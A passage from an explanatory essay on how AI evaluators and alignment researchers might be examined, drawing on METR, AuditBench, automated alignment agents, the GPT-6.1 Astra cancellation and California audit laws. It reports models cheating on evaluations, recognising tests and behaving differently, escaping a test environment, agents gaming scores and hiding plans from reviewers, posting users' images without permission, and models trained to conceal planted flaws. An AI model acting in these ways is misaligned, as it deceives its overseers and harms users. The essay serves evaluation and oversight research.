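METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, though most of the tasks take people a day or less. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so there was little to constrain the curve at that end. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. That range is also wide, but its upper limit is less than five times its lower limit.

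The intervals also don't include uncertainty about the scoring rule. Each one shows how much the estimate might vary if METR's treatment of cheating is right, so a result of over 270 hours under a different rule can be far outside an interval of 5 to 40 hours without any arithmetical mistake.

Each way of counting cheating has a reasonable defence. Counting it as failure makes sense for a customer who needs new software, because a model that can only copy an answer key is of little use to them. But the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. An evaluator worried about hackers could argue for counting cheating as success, because hackers don't follow rules and extracting hidden code takes skill. However, most real projects don't have a hidden answer, so this gives the model credit for work it may not be able to do.

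Discarding the cheating attempts gives an unbiased result only if the model cheated on tasks much like those it didn't cheat on. If it cheated mostly on tasks that were too hard for it, the remaining results would overstate its ability. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could have started with different data.

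An examiner could ask for the time horizon under METR's standard method, and the answer would be 11.3 hours. Naming the method makes the question fair, as it does for a confidence interval, but the answer doesn't help a regulator who wants to know how capable the model is. A more useful exam would give candidates all three results and ask for a half-page report to that regulator. Experienced evaluators would probably agree to fail a candidate who reported 11.3 hours without mentioning the model's cheating, but they might well disagree about whether a good report should give a best estimate.

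### From a score to a risk

METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would make fully automated AI research possible, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The time horizon couldn't support this conclusion, so METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference is reasonable, but the developer supplied part of the evidence. The trend would also be least reliable if a model's capabilities had jumped suddenly, when an accurate assessment would matter most.

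METR's interpretation of the model's bad behaviour is even harder to turn into a rule. METR found the open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar behaviour and would probably notice something worse. But it also wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Both views make sense, so a question such as "Model B misbehaves less in tests than model A, so which is safer?" can't be answered without a good deal of information about training and monitoring.

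More generally, models can behave differently when something suggests that they are in a test. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about other situations. Experts also disagree about what to do instead. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and wants evaluators to sample what models do when they seem unobserved. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the evaluation lab Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. An organisation could use both approaches, but examiners couldn't mark either expert's view as wrong.

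There is also little evidence that evaluations make AI safer. Developers can fix a fault that an evaluator finds, so some benefit is likely, but nobody has measured it by comparing the harm from well-tested and poorly tested models. Tests can themselves cause harm. In the Hugging Face incident, according to reports cited by PYMNTS, OpenAI's models escaped from their testing environment. Knowing how to isolate a test is therefore safety knowledge, and it would merit more than one or two exam questions.

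### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of whether a model can write software. It gives the model real problems from open-source projects and runs hidden tests on the model's code. OpenAI released it in 2024, after software developers checked that its 500 problems were fair.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and withdrew its support for the benchmark. It had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Frontier models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The two faults push scores in opposite directions, so adding or subtracting a few points could not correct for them.

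The 59.4 percent figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models often failed them. Problems with broken tests are more likely to be in that group, so the share in the rest of the benchmark is probably lower. The audit establishes that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4 percent, were flawed. An exam could fairly ask what the audit shows about the whole benchmark, since the 59.4 percent figure is easy to misuse.

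OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but that recommendation lasted less than five months. In July 2026, reviewers judged about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks to be broken.

An exam written in mid-2025 would very likely have accepted SWE-bench Verified as the better measure of coding ability, citing its human checks. That answer was wrong by the following February. If the examiners had quickly changed it to SWE-bench Pro, they would have had to change it again that summer. Yearly updates like IAPP's would have been too slow, and NCEES's cycle is much longer.

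More general advice held up much better. NAAIMES recommends inspecting a benchmark's questions by hand where possible and considering whether the model could have seen them. This advice would have applied equally well to either benchmark. An exam should therefore leave out the names of recommended benchmarks and test whether candidates can find the faults. One question could present a coding problem with its tests and ask whether the tests would reject a correct solution. The examiner can check the answer by writing such a solution and running the tests on it.

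### What evaluators have written for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It covers the conditions under which evaluators work, including conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises it for overlooking evaluators who recently worked for the company they are evaluating or have a pending job offer from it. He also argues that the standard can't stop evaluators from softening their findings in the hope that the company will invite them back.

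In September 2026 more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company for a time instead of testing its finished model from outside. The signatories want them to have:

- independence from the company, with no payment that depends on the findings
- "deep relevant technical expertise", from several organisations with different views
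- openness about their methods, findings and access
- protection from retaliation for reasonable methods or unwelcome conclusions
- the same access as the company's own senior risk staff

Some of these requirements could be put in an exam as they are. For example, nobody would defend an evaluator who accepted a bonus for a favourable report, but that rule would be as familiar to an accountant as to an AI researcher. The requirements for competence and method are much less definite. The letter doesn't specify how deep or relevant an evaluator's expertise must be, or what makes a method reasonable. Its signatories acknowledge that far more work is necessary, and they describe AEF-1 as one example of conditions that should become more standardised.

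Chiodo has a more demanding view of competence. He told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and that it can't audit a role for which it has no expert. By that standard, an evaluation team might need people who understand training data, computer security, model internals and the company's monitoring. A single exam could test what they all need to know about sampling and records, but it would be a poor way to check whether the team had the right mix of specialists. ISO/IEC 42006 raises the same difficulty because it treats competence as belonging to a team.

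### Embedded assessors

OpenAI began its own programme in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out protocols for matters such as scope, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. When researchers criticised the limits on access, OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI expects to share what it learns to help establish best practices. It has an interest in saying that no standards exist, since it could be judged against them, but the evaluators' own letter largely supports its claim.

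The four assignments are very different. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect behaviour such as deception. Such a review takes different experience from running evaluations.

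METR had published a more ambitious proposal in October, which would give evaluators about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Both arrangements count as embedded assessment, so an exam question about what such an assessment must include would have no agreed answer yet. That may change as the assessors publish reports and compare what they were able to find.

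Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an assignment that combines settled and unsettled parts of the work. A team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them. The team will study whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

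If the team reviewed a random sample of 3,000 sessions of internal use and found no attempt at subversion, any candidate who had studied the relevant statistics could calculate that, with 95 percent confidence, attempts occur in no more than about 0.1 percent of sessions. But the calculation assumes that Apollo's staff would recognise every attempt in the sample, and the candidate could not verify that assumption with a formula.

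## Alignment methods

Evaluators look for bad behaviour in a model, while alignment researchers try to train it out or find its cause inside the neural network. Alignment researchers have to know how to carry out a method and ought to know what it did in published tests. Somebody also has to judge whether the method will make a new model safe. An exam could cover the procedures well and the published tests fairly well. Judging a new model's safety matters most to the public, but few questions about it have a defensible answer.

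### Training on preferences

Developers commonly teach a chatbot how to behave with examples of better and worse answers. People compare two answers to the same request, or another model compares them using a written list of principles. In the classic version of the method, developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

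P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the rater should prefer A 73 percent of the time. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce answers with higher scores.

A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), leaves out the reward model. It adjusts the chatbot to minimise this quantity for each pair of answers:

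loss = ln(1 + (r/p)^β)

In this formula, p is the factor by which the probability of the preferred answer has changed since training began, r is the same factor for the rejected answer, and β controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. Before training, p and r are both 1, so the loss is 0.693. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. A candidate could calculate this loss, or explain what happens if someone swaps the labels on half of the pairs.

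*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence that preference training works. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. For power seeking, 95 percent of the methods they proposed used preference training, mostly DPO. For two other failures, the agents first trained the model to imitate good answers, then switched to preference training when that scored better. The best methods reduced all ten failures, though some did not rely on preferences.

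The same kind of training can also teach a model to hide its flaws. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave models hidden flaws and then trained them not to admit to them. One of its methods was KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. Evasive answers were labelled good and confessions bad, and the KTO models hid their flaws better than models trained by plain imitation. Nobody does this to a commercial chatbot on purpose, but raters who prefer answers that sound honest could reward a model for sounding honest, and the labels would then be wrong even if the training were run perfectly.

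Advice on how much training data to use becomes outdated quickly. Chen and colleagues note that one published training process, Tülu 3, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs, and Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons. They brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's alignment score with about 2,400 examples. The comparison favors their result, since the early version had already had some alignment training and the score covered only ten failures. Still, an examiner would now have trouble defending the 2024 answer to how many examples a developer needs.

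### Training on written rules

Developers can also write a specification of how a model should behave and train the model to reason about it before answering. Typically, a model with the specification in its prompt writes its reasoning and an answer for each of many requests. A second model selects the examples that apply the specification correctly. The developers then train the model on those examples without the specification in the prompt, so it has to learn the specification instead of looking it up. Then, during reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers against the specification.

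One worry is that the model only learns to recite the rules. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues tested a related technique in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. They did not train it to behave ethically, but it behaved measurably better even when nobody interrupted it. When they removed its internal representations of concepts such as "ethical" and "honest", most of the improvement disappeared. This is good evidence that the principles affected the behaviour, at least for that technique in those situations.

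A model also has to keep following its rules throughout a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long-running work after failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI discovered the need for this training only by using the model.

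An exam could test whether candidates can apply a specification. For example, a specification might require an agent to ask before it sends a user's files to an outside service. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to photo-sharing sites. Every candidate should call that a breach. It is less clear whether the agent may paste one line of a user's error message into a search engine, because two sensible developers could write different rules about it. Candidates would have to answer from the specification's text, just as they answer the AIGP's questions on the EU AI Act from the text of the Act.

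### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers want to check a model without relying on its self-reports. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder. At each step, a language model represents information as a long list of numbers, called activations, that mixes many concepts together. The autoencoder learns to rebuild this list from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as government regulation.

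An examiner could ask candidates to train a sparse autoencoder and measure how accurately it rebuilds the activations. Researchers disagree about whether the features give an auditor useful information, and AuditBench has evidence for both sides. Some of its models have a planted bias against AI regulation. On one of these, an AI investigator that could only chat with the model found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the bias in 8 of 16, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions.

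But Sheshadri and colleagues chose that case as an illustration, and three other tools did better on the same model, succeeding 14 or 15 times out of 16. Across all the models, sparse autoencoders provided little benefit. Sometimes the investigator failed to use the evidence they provided. On a model trained to cheat on programming tests, the features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the flaw. It's reasonable to conclude either that the tool doesn't help in practice or that a more capable investigator would have used it properly, so an exam shouldn't ask whether sparse autoencoders are useful for auditing.

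Gurnee and colleagues introduced a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words that the model is disposed to say at some point. For each layer of the network, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, J. To read a list of activations, h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own last step, W, which gives a score to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary:

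scores = W · norm(J · h)

The norm function only rescales the numbers. The logit lens, an older tool, leaves out the matrix J, which amounts to assuming that every layer represents concepts in the same way. For example, if a model has two activations, 3 counting toward the word "cat" and 2 toward "dog", the logit lens ranks "cat" first. If the later layers double the second number on average, J turns the activations into 3 and 4, and the Jacobian lens ranks "dog" first. Anyone with the same activations and J can reproduce this result by matrix multiplication.

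In published results, the lens produced the words "reward" and "bias" when applied to a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models. In another model, prone to writing malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick". During some alignment tests it produced "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised a test. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it previously hadn't. This matters to evaluators because a model's good behaviour in a test may depend on its recognising the test.

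However, Gurnee and colleagues already knew what was wrong with the two models trained to misbehave. An auditor who sees "trick" on the list for an unfamiliar model can't tell whether the model plans a trick or has spotted one. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary entry, and its output from roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Examiners could fairly ask whether an innocent list of words proves that a model has no harmful intentions. The correct answer is no, and it should stay correct for as long as anyone uses the lens.

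### Finding a planted flaw

To test whether auditors can detect a hidden problem in a model, researchers need to know what the problem is. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, researchers gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting weaknesses in its reward models and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In another exercise that year, auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models from their answers alone. Exercises with human auditors are slow, and they are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't take part again.

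AuditBench replaces the teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its designers planted 14 flaws in copies of the same open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as constant flattery, are obvious. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or made-up citations about AI safety, appear only in certain conversations. The designers planted each flaw with either sample conversations or documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

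The investigator can always chat with the model and set its instructions, and in most conditions it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it makes ten guesses about the flaw. Another model decides whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool:

| Investigator's access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
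| Chat and honesty steering, which alters the model's activations | 22.3% |
| Chat and results from Petri, an automated audit tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and a helper that writes the beginnings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals, but they require control over the format of the conversation, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. Two tools made the investigator perform worse. With honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. When given Petri's results, the investigator asked the model about a third as many questions of its own.

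How a model was trained affected the investigator's success at least as much as the tool did. The investigator's average success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model, which had learned its flaw from documents and its secrecy from imitation. The rate was 22.2 percent on the hardest type, which had learned its flaw from conversations and its secrecy from KTO, and no tool beat plain chat on that type by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type best resembles a future frontier model, so a company can't use these results to decide which tool to rely on.

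### A practical exam with planted flaws

An exam could give candidates such a model, some tools and a day to write a report on what is wrong with the model. They would have to form a hypothesis, choose a tool, follow up the results and drop false leads. The examiners would already know the answer, as with ARENA's failed steering experiment.

The exam would need new flaws at every sitting, because AuditBench's models and training data are public. A candidate who had memorised its 14 flaws could name ten at random and include the right one 71 percent of the time. The models would also have to be equally difficult from one sitting to the next. If candidates had to solve two out of three models, someone with a 51.3 percent chance on each would pass 52 percent of the time, but only 13 percent of the time if harder models cut that chance to 22.2 percent.

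Some of the models should have no planted flaw, because a real auditor must also know when to report finding nothing. The answer key might still be incomplete, since Llama already had quirks before any were planted, and AuditBench did not remove them. A candidate who found a real problem that the examiners had missed, but not the planted one, could fail and have good grounds to appeal.

Passing would show that a candidate can find a known general kind of flaw in a deliberately altered model. That skill is valuable, and neither the AIGP nor the AAIA tests anything like it. But a planted flaw comes from brief training on one behaviour, which may leave clearer traces inside the model than a flaw that developed over months. The candidate also knows there is probably a flaw to find. Someone who passed could still miss a flaw that nobody had imagined, or find one and badly misjudge its importance.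 Employers shouldn't treat a pass as proof that the holder can certify a new model as safe.

### Automated alignment researchers

The strongest evidence that alignment knowledge works is the study by Chen and colleagues, who measured how much alignment methods reduced ten failures, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception, giving in to jailbreaks, hallucination and social bias. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and shared their results before trying again.

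An agent's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that its method closed. If a model is honest in 60 percent of cases and training raises that to 90 percent, the method has closed 75 percent of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues combined with a geometric mean so that agents couldn't succeed by doing well on a single test. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 80 percent of the gap on one and 20 percent on the other scores 40 percent. If it closes none of the gap on the second, it scores zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

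On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly to longer conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. For these failures, alignment methods do quite well on the third test, whether there is evidence that the knowledge improves safety, and their evidence is more direct than that for any of the certificates.

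When Chen and colleagues tested which parts of their system mattered, the complete version closed 23 percent of the gap on sycophancy in one comparison and 29 percent in another. They measured behaviour on tests rather than harm to users, and they didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which frontier models undergo.

The study compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

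The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all the ideas were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, compared with about 1.0 for the best of four, which is roughly the number of human ideas for each failure. The comparison also left out many of the strongest researchers, who may work at frontier companies.

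The study complicates exam design because companies may soon automate the procedures that are easiest to examine. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. Choosing benchmarks takes judgement about which failures matter, and agents can't fix a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

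People would also have to supervise the agents, and some of that work would make good exam questions. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model for another chance at a higher score. In others, it made training data that imitated the benchmark, or it disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. An examiner could give candidates a training script and a description of the method, and ask whether the two match.

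### GPT-6.1 Astra fails its alignment tests

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She told the Wall Street Journal that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done during a task, and that it more often pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools in unsafe ways.

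OpenAI's tests detected the problem before it released the model to the public, so knowing how to test for alignment had a practical benefit. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, and although its staff presumably still knew everything they had known then, their methods produced a less aligned model. Success with one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, even within the same company.

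The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse on two evaluations but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't judge how serious the decline was. An examiner therefore couldn't give candidates the scores and ask whether OpenAI had made the right decision.

OpenAI also had to weigh the risk of a model exceeding its permitted scope against the risk of it giving up too early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at avoiding "model laziness", in which a model stops before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles. A model that asks permission at every step would stay within scope but be nearly useless. Engineers can agree that both faults are bad and still balance them differently, so a question about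 the right balance would have several defensible answers.

OpenAI now plans to look for the root cause and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Both steps are sensible, and any exam candidate could list them, but OpenAI can find out whether they will work on the next model only by training and testing it.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI proposed a stricter procedure because it was uncertain about its models. In August 2026 it paused its largest reinforcement learning run to "establish more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any such frontier run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the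 kind of argument that AMLAS helps engineers make for a car.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers argue that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, for example because the systems are incapable of it. The argument from incapability gets weaker as models improve, and developers then have to rely more on evidence about alignment and safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) held that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still called the debate about frontier AI "nascent".

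Asking for the argument this early makes sense after the Hugging Face attack. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how a company later uses or sells the model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should check their training data, penalise models that exploit the test environment, track whether models recognise tests, and keep records that no agent can alter. They should also hide a model's written reasoning from automated graders, because the model might otherwise learn to write reasoning that looks harmless while behaving just as badly.

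Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. An examiner could easily ask whether training may continue when the head of safety objects and everyone else approves. Under OpenAI's guidelines, it may not. But the question is about authority, much like those in the auditor exams, and a candidate could answer it without knowing anything about alignment.

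The technical parts are harder to grade. OpenAI wants developers to set thresholds that block a run if a model recognises tests too often, but it would be hard to justify choosing 5 percent over 2 or 10 percent. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that fully implementing the guidelines would be a great improvement, but doubts that the result would be a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also objects that the guidelines don't count attempted misbehaviour as an incident if something prevents it.

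Candidates could still look for the weak point in a safety case, as with AMLAS. Suppose a developer argues that a model is honest because it passed 500 honesty tests, but internal evidence suggests that it recognised most of them as tests. Any competent reviewer should find that gap. A few questions like this, each with a serious fault planted in the argument, would suit an exam about as well as the models with planted flaws. They would test whether candidates can reject a bad argument, which is easier than deciding that a good one is sufficient.

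OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases. It also states that during research the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so OpenAI depends heavily on isolating its models. Another developer might reasonably strike a different balance, since there is no common standard for how much isolation a given amount of evidence of alignment can replace.

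OpenAI has since proposed that all frontier companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants to base those levels on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Candidates could easily calculate that. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two companies could therefore calculate perplexity correctly and still disagree about which of their models has reached the limit.

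## Laws that call for qualified AI auditors

AI companies may need years to agree on where their safety limits belong, but lawmakers want outsiders to check the companies' models sooner than that. Several governments have written rules or plans for AI auditors without waiting for the field to settle what an auditor must know. None of the five measures in this table sets an exam or a syllabus:

| Measure | What the auditor must know | Who decides |
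|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 | Whatever the particular audit requires | The auditing firm, subject to any standards the state adopts later |
| California's SB 813 | How to assess AI risks and choose metrics and methods | A state agency |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enough to demonstrate competence, including experience with frontier safety experts | No board or registry exists |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The risk in question and how to run evaluations | The developer, under EU supervision |
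| UK roadmap for AI assurance | Left to a future skills framework | A consortium that the government convenes |

### California's registry

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405: "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." AB 1405 has detailed rules on auditors' independence but is much less specific about what they must know.

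According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering, but the law doesn't provide for any assessment of a firm's competence before it registers.

Firms must list any relevant certifications they hold, so a firm with none can still register. They must also submit a standard operating procedure, which is more informative because it has to cite any standards the firm applies and describe the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. A firm that claims its red teaming finds 90 percent of a model's weaknesses would have to explain how it got that figure. But auditors have a reason to stay vague, since a firm that makes no such claims has nothing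 to explain.

The law requires competence, but firms judge for themselves whether they meet the requirement. They must ensure that the people on an audit "collectively possess" the knowledge, skills and abilities the audit requires, including any specialised expertise. As in ISO/IEC 42006, the requirement applies to the team as a whole. The state can investigate if somebody reports a violation, and it can remove a firm from the registry after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. Complaints about weak technical work may be rare, though, because the auditor sends its report to the audited company, which has little reason to complain about an auditor that found nothing wrong.

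AB 1405 allows for an exam later, because registered auditors must follow any competence standards that the state's Government Operations Agency adopts. But if licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules when they perform these audits, the law treats them as meeting its independence and competence requirements, including any standards the agency adds. If the agency introduced an AI exam in 2030, an accounting firm could argue that its staff didn't have to take it. The accountants' code does require professional competence, but the California Board of Accountancy would investigate a breach, and its expertise is in accounting.

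The exemption makes some sense because the audits mostly cover controls. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An accountant can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework, but not whether those tests were good enough.

### Choosing the independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier, the independent verification organisation (IVO). According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state will give this title to auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in "identifying the metrics and methodologies" for that assessment. This expertise is much closer to AI safety engineering than anything in AB 1405. The agency must consider whether an applicant has staff or contractors with "sufficient technical expertise", but the law doesn't define "sufficient".

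Applicants have to propose their own benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods. This is sensible in a field without standard procedures, but it means that state officials need to know a lot themselves. Suppose two firms apply to assess whether models can hack. One proposes 500 multiple-choice questions on network security, and the other proposes ten practice networks with simulated defenders. For a model that succeeds about half the time, the margin of error would be about four percentage points for the first firm and about 30 for the second. An official who knew some statistics but had never tested a model might choose the first firm, although its method doesn't measure whether a model can break into anything.

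Earlier drafts gave officials and auditors a larger role. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July (*SB 813*, 2026) would have created a seven-member commission to write audit standards itself and review them every year. One seat was for an academic who had researched AI safety, and another for the president of the Board of Accountancy or a designee. The commission would have considered whether an IVO could verify that a system's level of risk was appropriate and would stay so. Under the enacted law, the agency mainly considers existing standards and sets criteria for choosing IVOs, and an IVO has to be able to assess risks and choose ways to measure them. Legislators may have had political reasons for the change, but the enacted law fits the state of the field better, because evaluators can defend a choice of metric more easily than a judgement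 that a risk is appropriate.

The enacted law also requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and to report their findings to the Legislature. These groups could begin to agree on what evaluators should know, since competitors would have to discuss methods with each other. However, their task is to advise on standards and criteria for organisations. The law doesn't require a survey of practitioners or a list of what an individual should know.

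On September 18, Newsom brought the deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency must now publish its requirements and criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before the date in SB 813. It must open the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, 13 months before the date in AB 1405. The order doesn't mention the section of AB 1405 that bans unregistered audits, so the ban still begins on January 1, 2029, and registration is optional until then.

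After the order, the agency therefore had less than eight months to write its criteria. That is enough time to compare existing standards and hold some meetings, but not to develop an exam at the usual pace. NCEES took about five years to complete its latest update of the civil engineering exams.

### A proposal to license IVOs

The order also called for recommendations on stronger laws, and the state released them on November 18 in a report titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and the design of legal systems for AI. The report recommends that California license IVOs and be able to revoke the licences of those without enough independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations aren't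 law, and the earliest legislators could introduce bills based on them is December 7.

The report's proposals would also change who decides what counts as safe. In September, Newsom asked about verifying companies' safety frameworks against standards that an IVO considered adequate. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) now proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would give auditors an outside criterion, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide. But the state would have to specify thresholds and methods that evaluators still disagree on.

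These licences would go to organisations, so California could introduce them without examining individual evaluators. The state already licenses both hospitals and the doctors who work in them, but in AI evaluation it would license only the organisations. An IVO could therefore lose its best evaluators and keep its licence until someone noticed they had left.

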